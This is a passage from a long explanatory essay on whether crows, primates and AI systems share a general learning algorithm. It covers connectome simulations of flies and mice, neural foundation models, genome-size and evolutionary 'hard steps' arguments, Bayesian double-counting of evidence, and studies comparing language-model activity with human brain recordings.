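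A much larger simulation, run in 2025 on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, covered the whole mouse cortex. It had about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* says researchers can use the model to study how seizures spread or how brain waves support attention. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on it, called it a "technical milestone", which seems right. The model's biological details came from atlases that combine data from many mice, so it contains nothing that any particular mouse had learned.

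The 2025 map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex removes some of the guesswork about how a neuron's connections relate to what it responds to. The MICrONS Consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then used electron microscopes to trace the wiring of the same tissue, which contains roughly 500 million synapses. They found that excitatory neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect to one another, as Hebbian learning would predict. But the map shows the tissue at one moment, after the mouse had died, and many learning rules could have produced the same connections.

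Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, think a shortage of data is now a more basic limit than computing power. Very few datasets combine wiring and activity from the same animal. Most wiring maps also leave out the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts, and simulations still mostly omit neuromodulators, the chemicals that Aru and other critics consider important.

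### Networks trained to predict neural activity

A neural foundation model learns to predict recorded brain activity without a theory of how the circuit works. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* compares such models to chatbots. The models train on activity from many animals and learn patterns that carry over to new animals. One model of the mouse visual cortex can predict how neurons will respond to new images, according to Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Building AI simulations of the human brain*. Such a model can also identify a neuron's visual area from its activity and distinguish up to 11 types of excitatory cell.

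A model can predict a network's responses perfectly without replicating its algorithm, so Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute goes too far in describing foundation models as replicating the brain's "fundamental algorithms". For example, with a connection strength of 2 and no expectation from above, the small predictive coding network settles on half its input. Someone who recorded only the inputs and the settled estimates could train a model that halved each input. The model would predict the estimates perfectly, even for inputs it had never seen, but it would contain no predictions of the input, no errors and no learning rule. If experience then changed the connection strength to 2.5, the network would settle on 40% of its input and the model would be wrong.

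Recordings of each intermediate step, or of how responses change during learning, would make this mistake less likely. But a big enough model might predict those recordings too without revealing the rule that produces them. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026), the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick objects that nobody can explain "one black box with another black box".

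A predictive model can still help researchers find an algorithm. They can run millions of experiments on it that would be impossible in a living animal, then test the most interesting results on real neurons. They can also examine the model's internal mechanisms. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* argues that researchers should first identify these mechanisms, then interfere with them to find out which ones make the model resemble the brain.

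Human recordings are much coarser. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that Stanford University announced a plan in November 2026 to train a model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The researchers expect to spend five years collecting the data, using magnetoencephalography, which detects magnetic fields from outside the head, and MRI scans that track blood flow. The model might predict which regions become active during a task, but because neither method records single neurons, researchers could hardly use it to work out how one synapse learns.

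### Simulated flies and human-sized networks

Fruit flies are the best test of whether a full wiring map is enough, because researchers have several such maps. The newest covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord. In *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026), Google Research, which helped make the map, called it the largest brain map to date. It contains 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types, according to *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025).

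In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues used an earlier map to simulate about 140,000 neurons from a female fly. Each model neuron added up its inputs, gradually lost charge, and fired when it reached a threshold. When the researchers activated sugar-sensing neurons in the model, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and are necessary for the fly to start feeding, according to the paper's abstract, as quoted by Futurism. For an inherited behaviour like this, a wiring map and very simple model neurons seem to be enough to trace the main pathway.

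In March 2026, Eon Systems, the San Francisco company where Shiu works, connected this model to a simulated body. The virtual fly walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) makes a more modest claim than some reports, which described this as uploading a fly. The brain model sent signals such as "turn" or "go forward" through a handful of neurons, and separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The team set by hand how strongly each signal affected the body. The fly's visual system was active but had little influence on its behaviour, and the model had almost no capacity to learn.

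Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington responded by connecting a simulated fly body to the wiring of the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and no legs. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, they trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. Realistic walking is therefore not evidence that a simulation contains a realistic fly brain.

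eLife's reviewers agreed with this warning but asked for more controls in their comments on *The digital sphinx*. The worm's circuit can produce rhythms, which might have helped the legs. To find out, Brunton's team could replace the worm's wiring with random wiring and check whether the fly still walked. A reviewer also suspected that more complicated behaviour, such as finding a way by sight, would be harder to produce with the wrong brain. Those behaviours would make better tests for anyone who claims to have emulated a fly.

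Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. A chatbot trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably make something up. The same standard is useful for judging human-sized brain simulations. In CerebroSim, Feng and colleagues ran 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer, using brain scans to guide the wiring. Such scans can't show individual synapses, and to save computer memory, the program regenerates connections from a formula whenever it needs them. So the detailed wiring of this human-sized network does not come from any person.

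The mouse brain is probably the next realistic target for a full map. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping its 70 million neurons would take up to 17 years and billions of dollars. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now puts it at about five years and $100 million, thanks to better microscopy and AI that traces neurons. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. On the five-year estimate, a full map could not be finished until well after that.

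A simulation built from a complete map of a mouse brain could test a proposed learning rule, because a wrong rule should eventually produce the wrong behaviour or connections. Researchers would still have to think of the rule first, so this approach may depend on people who start from algorithms.

### Models fitted to both birds and mammals

Researchers have applied a few models of particular tasks to both mammals and birds. One Bayesian model reproduces how monkeys and crows misjudge numbers, and divisive normalisation predicts how extra colours affect working-memory neurons in both animals. These models describe what trained animals do with numbers or colours, but not how their brains learned to do it.

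Rao and Ballard, O'Reilly and Hawkins all based their proposals on the mammalian cortex, and none of them fitted their proposal to recordings from birds. The large simulations above are of rodent, human and fly brains. The essay in The Transmitter takes its examples of shared activity patterns from monkeys and mice, but suggests using foundation models to compare more distantly related species.

Crows and monkeys would be a good first pair, because researchers have recorded neurons in both during the moving-dot task. They could train a model on the monkey recordings, then train it to predict the activity of a crow's neurons from a small amount of data. If it learned faster than a model first trained on scrambled recordings, the two species would share some patterns of activity. The researchers would also need to train a model on artificial networks that had learned the task by different rules.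 If that model did equally well, the shared patterns could come from the task itself.

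## What the likeness implies for building general intelligence

Even if crows and monkeys turned out to run the same algorithm, it wouldn't follow that a program running it would be generally intelligent, or that people could find the algorithm soon. Two further arguments are used to support these conclusions. The simplicity argument is that the algorithm must be short because the genome is small and the cortex repeats its circuits. The repeated-evolution argument is that the algorithm can't be very hard to find because evolution has produced so many clever animals.

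### How short the algorithm could be

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole genome fits into about 750 megabytes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, has argued from this figure that the brain's design must be fairly simple. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, so the genetic information that describes the brain must take up even less space. The repeated circuit also supports the conclusion that the design is fairly simple.

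But 750 megabytes is a high limit for a computer program, enough for about 19 million lines of code at 40 characters a line. If only a thousandth of that described how the cortex learns, a programmer would still have to work out about 19,000 lines.

The genome is also an incomplete description of the brain. It works inside a cell that already has the machinery to read it, and chemistry folds each protein into shape without further instructions. A programmer who needed a protein's effect would have to write code for it.

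A short algorithm can also be very hard to find. A program of 1,000 bits takes up about as much space as this sentence, but there are roughly 10³⁰¹ different programs of that length. Programmers don't search blindly, so this number exaggerates the difficulty they face, but it shows why an algorithm's length is a poor guide to how long it will take to find. Short programs aren't always easy to understand, either. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* mentions very simple programs that may run forever for no reason that anyone could ever explain.

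### Why human intelligence is weak evidence about evolution

The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec argue that if evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to produce it too. Moravec compares this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two forms of this argument. In one, engineers rerun evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating a billion years of evolution in one year, with about 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed about 10¹⁶. Engineers could take many shortcuts that evolution didn't, but nobody knows how much computation these would save. The other form, which doesn't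 depend on this calculation, is that if a blind search found a workable design for intelligence, such designs can't be very rare, so engineers should find one too.

Both forms assume that the evolution of intelligence wasn't just luck. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who wonders about it lives on a planet where it did evolve. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect, and because of it, people seem unable to learn how hard intelligence is to evolve from the fact that they evolved.

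Philosophers disagree about whether this is right. Suppose a coin toss decides how many people wake up alone in numbered rooms: ten if it lands heads, a thousand if it lands tails. You wake up in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from the people who woke up. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms after heads but had a 1% chance after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101, or about 99%. Under the self-indication assumption, you should also treat your existence as evidence for possibilities with more people. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, which cancels the first effect and leaves heads at 50%.

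Applied to planets, the self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because easy evolution would produce vastly more observers. It would favour this view even against very strong contrary evidence, and Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to such a firm conclusion from almost no observations. Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that humans evolved is uninformative about how easily intelligence evolves, so anyone who accepts that assumption needs other evidence.

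### What crows and octopuses add

Crows can provide some of that evidence, because people would have existed to ask the question even if birds had not become intelligent. Suppose crow-level intelligence evolves outside the observers' own lineage on either all Earth-like planets or only 1% of them. Finding crows on Earth multiplies the odds of the first possibility over the second by 100.

Octopuses are a stronger case than birds because the last ancestor they shared with people lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Birds and mammals split much later, from an ancestor that already had a pallium. Together, these cases make it unlikely that learning, memory and tool use were extremely hard to evolve once nervous systems existed.

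These lineages could still have inherited some of the same luck from a common ancestor. Nervous systems may have evolved only once, and all these animals inherited them. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which an early common ancestor already had. The ancestor of octopuses and people might likewise have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible.

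The intelligence of crows also doesn't show that the remaining steps to human intelligence are easy. Shulman and Bostrom point to chess programs, which beat every human player with methods that don't carry over to other tasks. A crow's algorithm might similarly stop improving long before it reached a mathematician's ability, no matter how many neurons ran it. In slides on the website of MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, Shulman allows that human intelligence may be a hard step beyond that of chimpanzees, crows and octopuses. Only one living species has taken that step, but this isn't good evidence that the step is hard, because the first species to develop technology may prevent others from following.

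The timing of evolution provides another clue. Call a step hard if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among the planets that complete n hard steps in time, the share that do so within the first fraction f of the habitable period is

share = fⁿ

Earth has perhaps a billion habitable years left, so people appeared about four-fifths of the way through its habitable period. If intelligence required one hard step, meaning an evolutionary change unlikely to happen in the time available, 80% of the planets that produce intelligence would do so that early. With seven hard steps, 21% would, and with twenty, only about 1%. Intelligence therefore probably didn't depend on dozens of hard steps. The same model implies that at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since people and chimpanzees shared an ancestor, because two would rarely happen so close together.

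This is encouraging for anyone who thinks human brains mostly have more of what ape brains have. But the model can't detect dead ends. If most planets quickly evolve a kind of nervous system that never gets beyond the level of a crow and crowds out better kinds, intelligent species would be rare, but those that did evolve would appear no later. An engineer who copied a crow's algorithm might be copying such a dead end, though people can abandon a bad design more easily than evolution can.

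### Counting the same evidence twice

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project uses findings like these to estimate whether further gains in intelligence will be easy once AI reaches roughly human level. One finding is that the cortex is uniform. Another is that people differ greatly in scientific ability despite having the same basic brain, which suggests that small changes can make a large difference. The project uses Bayes' rule to combine the findings, comparing how likely each would be if gains were easy and if they were hard.

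Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose you start out thinking that easy and hard gains are equally likely, and that the cortex has a 0.8 probability of being uniform if gains are easy and 0.4 if they are hard. Then you learn that it is uniform:

P(easy) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

Now add a second finding, that birds have a similar circuit, and give it the same two likelihoods. If the findings are independent, the calculation becomes

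P(easy) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.80

But suppose birds and mammals inherited the same circuit and it has barely changed since. The bird result would then follow from the mammal result whether gains are easy or hard, so it would add no evidence and the probability would stay at 67%.

| How the bird finding relates to the mammal finding | Its likelihood if gains are easy | Its likelihood if gains are hard | P(easy) after both |
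|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8 | 0.4 | 80% |
| Partly dependent | 0.9 | 0.75 | 71% |
| A repetition | 1 | 1 | 67% |

The project uses a naive Bayes classifier, which assumes that the row for independent findings always applies. The middle row is more realistic for birds and mammals because, although the 2025 studies favour separate evolution for at least part of the circuit, it evolved in both lineages from inherited cells and inputs.

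The small genome and the repeated circuit overlap as evidence in the same way. A small genome would force any large brain to repeat its circuits, even if its algorithm were useless for general intelligence. Someone who counts the two as separate evidence of a simple, powerful algorithm will end up too confident.

The example also assumes that the findings are certain. If the cortex turned out not to be uniform, the same numbers would reduce the probability of easy gains to 25%. Someone 80% sure of uniformity should therefore take a weighted average:

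0.8 × 67% + 0.2 × 25% = 58%

If someone is 60% sure that the cortex is uniform, the estimate stays at 50%, because the starting assumptions already implied a 60% chance of uniformity. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the cortex is uniform, so uniformity can't support a large change of mind about AI.

### AI that doesn't copy the cortex

When Jeff Hawkins published *On Intelligence* in 2004, brains were the only working examples of general intelligence. AI has since become a second source of evidence. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, do a growing share of those companies' research, and have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

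Engineers built these systems by training large networks of simple units to predict text and then training them further, without working out what a cortical column does. The economist Robin Hanson once called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, because a mind would also need a lot of good content. The results strongly contradict this prediction. But Hanson was partly right about content, since the networks got much of theirs from human writing.

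The claim that one general way of learning can produce many abilities therefore no longer depends on evidence from brains. Brains could still provide evidence of a better way, one that needs much less data or no human writing. A young crow, for example, learns about its world without reading. If crows and apes share a procedure that makes this possible, engineers would have a good reason to try to copy it.

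Saving energy is a weaker reason. Byrnes estimates that a computer could use about 10,000 times as much power as a human brain before its electricity cost as much as a worker on the local minimum wage. The brain uses 20 watts, so the computer would use 200 kilowatts, which would cost $14 an hour at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Researchers draw opposite lessons about brains from the success of AI. According to The Transmitter, many scientists think low-level details don't matter, because AI systems produce humanlike output despite being unlike brains. They see AI as another case, like crows and apes, of different parts running a simple, general kind of learning. Thomas Naselaris, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, told Quanta Magazine that AI researchers are "discovering new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating human biology. According to an essay in The Transmitter's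 *Machine learning* section, intelligence is not exclusive to the brain, and AI will probably keep moving away from neuroscience.

If there are many routes to general intelligence, the success of AI still supports the view that simple rules are enough, but it is little evidence that brains follow those rules. The likeness between crows and apes would also matter less to engineers, who could build general intelligence without finding out what the two animals share.

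AI isn't a fully independent case, either. The artificial neuron began in 1943 as a model of real neurons, and discoveries about the visual cortex of cats inspired convolutional networks, but backpropagation did not come directly from neuroscience. AI also avoids the observation selection effect, because people would have existed to notice if engineers had failed.

### Measuring how alike language models and brains are

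Researchers can test whether AI took a different route by comparing activity inside a language model with recordings of people's brain activity. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), with five sets of brain recordings. The researchers gave each model the same sentences that people had read or heard, and recorded the activity of the 128 units that responded most selectively to language. They then fitted a formula that predicts activity in the brain's language network from a weighted sum of those units' activity, and tested it on stories or topics they hadn't used to fit it.

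Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would not predict them perfectly. The researchers therefore divided each result by how well other people's brains predict the same recordings:

score = correlation for the model / correlation for other people

If a model's predictions correlated at 0.2 with the recordings, for instance, and predictions from other people's brains correlated at 0.4, the score would be 0.5.

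The researchers repeated the test at 34 points in training, during which each model read about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Brain scores hardly changed for the first 128 million tokens, rose sharply to a peak at around 8 billion, then levelled off or fell. Scores on grammar tests followed a similar pattern, but scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning kept improving long after the brain scores had stopped. Larger models were not reliably more brainlike when the researchers compared the same number of units in each.

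*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that, during training, a language model became better at predicting activity in the left side of the brain than in the right at about the point when it began to write well-formed prose. The change did not coincide with progress in mathematics or common-sense reasoning.

Both results suggest that the likeness mainly concerns the form of language. The human language network responds weakly to arithmetic, and people with damage confined to it can still do mathematics and reason. A model that resembles this network could therefore prove a theorem by a very different procedure from the one people use, and comparing the model with the language network alone would not reveal the difference.

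The scores may also mean less than they seem to. Untrained models, whose connections are still random, scored about half as well as trained ones. In *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and Song found that simple features, such as a word's position and how fast words arrive, fully explained untrained models' scores on the recordings they examined. These features also predicted brain activity about as well as trained models did. AlKhamissi and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation, since untrained networks did best when they combined information across words and included signals for word position.

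*Open reviews* (2025) explains a more basic problem with earlier studies. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a moment later, so if researchers shuffle the data before dividing it into training and test sets, near-copies of the test data end up in the training set, and a poor model can look good. Two main results of an influential 2021 study depended on such shuffling. AlKhamissi and colleagues instead kept whole topics out of the training set, which halved trained models' raw scores on one set of recordings.

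Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, had already argued against relying too much on brain scores. Defenders have answered some of the doubts. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* finds that the correlations persist with fewer dimensions and different measures of similarity, and occur only in models trained on human language. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) finds that the likeness also holds across Mandarin, English and French, but that neither next-word prediction nor the way models compress information explains which of their layers best match the brain. The likeness may come largely from word meanings, which any system that understood a story would have to represent.

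*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports an experiment, not just a correlation. The researchers altered models to predict brain activity badly while still being able to model language. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than control models, so whatever makes a model brainlike seems to help it with language. That could be knowledge about language rather than a shared way of learning, since removing such knowledge would harm both brain prediction and task performance.

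Studies also disagree about whether larger models are more brainlike. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) finds that models with 3 billion parameters match the brain as well as ones with 7 to 14 billion, while models with 1 billion do much worse. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites several studies in which larger models were more brainlike, and one in which the advantage shrank or reversed after the researchers corrected for larger models having more numbers to fit.

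*Only Brains Align with Brains* describes a stricter test for vision, which checks whether a model that matches one visual area also has that area's pattern of similarities to the rest of the visual cortex. These patterns vary little from person to person, but even top-ranked models often fail to reproduce them. Models that match a single area almost equally well can differ sharply on this test, so a good match to one area isn't enough to show that a model computes what the area does.

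### Specialised parts in a uniform network

The human brain uses largely separate networks for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about other people and reasoning about physical objects. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for the same division in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, a comparison that bears directly on the dispute about uniformity.

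The researchers used 46 tasks, each made up of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the change of answer and selected the top 0.1%. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, while tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. They then gave a task's most important neurons the activity those neurons would have had for the other problem in the pair. This reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

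Some neuroscientists think the brain divides up its work because using few neurons for each task saves energy. Language models specialised without any pressure to save energy in training. This helps the uniformity view with one of its harder problems, the specialised regions of the human cortex. Those regions don't have to reflect different innate algorithms, since a repeated design that learns by one rule can divide up its own work.

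The likeness is weaker evidence that every intelligent system must have these particular divisions. The models learned from text written by people whose brains have these divisions, and the researchers chose tasks to fit them. The models' specialised neurons are also mixed together in the same layers, whereas the cortex has distinct regions in much the same places from person to person. Learning alone may not explain why those places are so consistent, but a shared wiring plan could.

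### Whether machine learning has found the cortex's method

Beren Millidge, a neuroscientist, and Byrnes both believe that the cortex runs a fairly simple and general algorithm, but they disagree about whether engineers already have something equivalent. Millidge has written that machine learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Byrnes calls the cortex's learning algorithm "the secret sauce of human intelligence" and thinks today's AI still lacks it.

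Models of the brain give Millidge's position some support. Rui Ponte Costa's laboratory at the University of Oxford built a model in which the layers of the cortex carry out self-supervised learning, which means learning by predicting parts of the input, much as language models do. Costa says the layered cortex "may be purpose-built" for this. If so, the bird's NCL, which has no such layers, must either learn in the same way with a different arrangement or do something else.

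A defender of Millidge's view adds that several different network designs now perform about as well as transformers. This suggests that the details of a design matter less than its scale, and that the cortex could be another design of the same general kind. The cortex might look unfamiliar because neurons can't run backpropagation in its usual form. But the network designs might also perform alike because they are all limited by learning from similar data towards similar goals, and the cortex might do something that none of them does.

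Antikythera's *Ourselves* reviews the standard objections to comparing deep learning with brains, some of which are weaker than they seem. One objection is that artificial networks can have a hundred layers, while a signal in the brain often has time to cross only a few synapses before the animal must act. But a network with feedback can reuse one layer a hundred times, and can give a rough answer early when time is short. Another objection is that images discovered in 2018 fooled artificial networks in bizarre ways, which many people took as proof that the networks saw nothing like animals do. But experiments in 2022 found that the primate visual system was just as easy to fool.

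Critics also suggest that a transformer and a cortex might pick up the same patterns only because both learn from the same world, a doubt that applies to the crow and monkey recordings too. The cortex could learn everything a transformer learns and still have abilities the transformer lacks.

The evidence is mixed on one critic's claim that the cortex clearly differs from artificial networks because it can't learn conditioned responses, which they learn easily. An animal can learn to blink at a tone that overlaps with a puff of air to the eye, and this depends mainly on the cerebellum. But if there is a gap between the tone and the puff, the animal also needs its hippocampus and part of its prefrontal cortex. The cortex evidently contributes to some conditioning, so this example doesn't settle the dispute.

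A third position came from a reader of Byrnes's work who has built models of the basal ganglia. This reader thinks the cortex and transformers both build a large predictive model of the world in roughly the same way, and that AI lacks an equivalent of the structures below the cortex. General intelligence would then need some additions to a language model, not a new learning algorithm. This is awkward for Byrnes, who also thinks those structures steer what the cortex learns. If an AI system fails at something people find easy, the failure alone can't show whether the system needs a better equivalent of the cortex or better steering.

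AI's recent achievements somewhat support Millidge's view. It is now hard to argue that solving a famous open problem in mathematics requires an ingredient found only in brains. But these achievements don't show that the cortex works the same way as AI, or settle whether the cortex has a method for learning quickly from little experience. Millidge's quoted claim is also only about "many" of the cortex's secrets, so Byrnes could still be right about an important one.

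Comparing a neural network with a crow could help to test this. Researchers could train a current network only on what a young crow sees, hears and feels, with no human writing, and then give both the same problems. If the network learned about as fast as the crow, Byrnes's missing ingredient would look less necessary. If it needed a thousand times as much experience, the network would be missing something, but that could be the crow's inborn interests as easily as its learning algorithm. To find out which, the researchers would have to give the network similar interests and run the test again.
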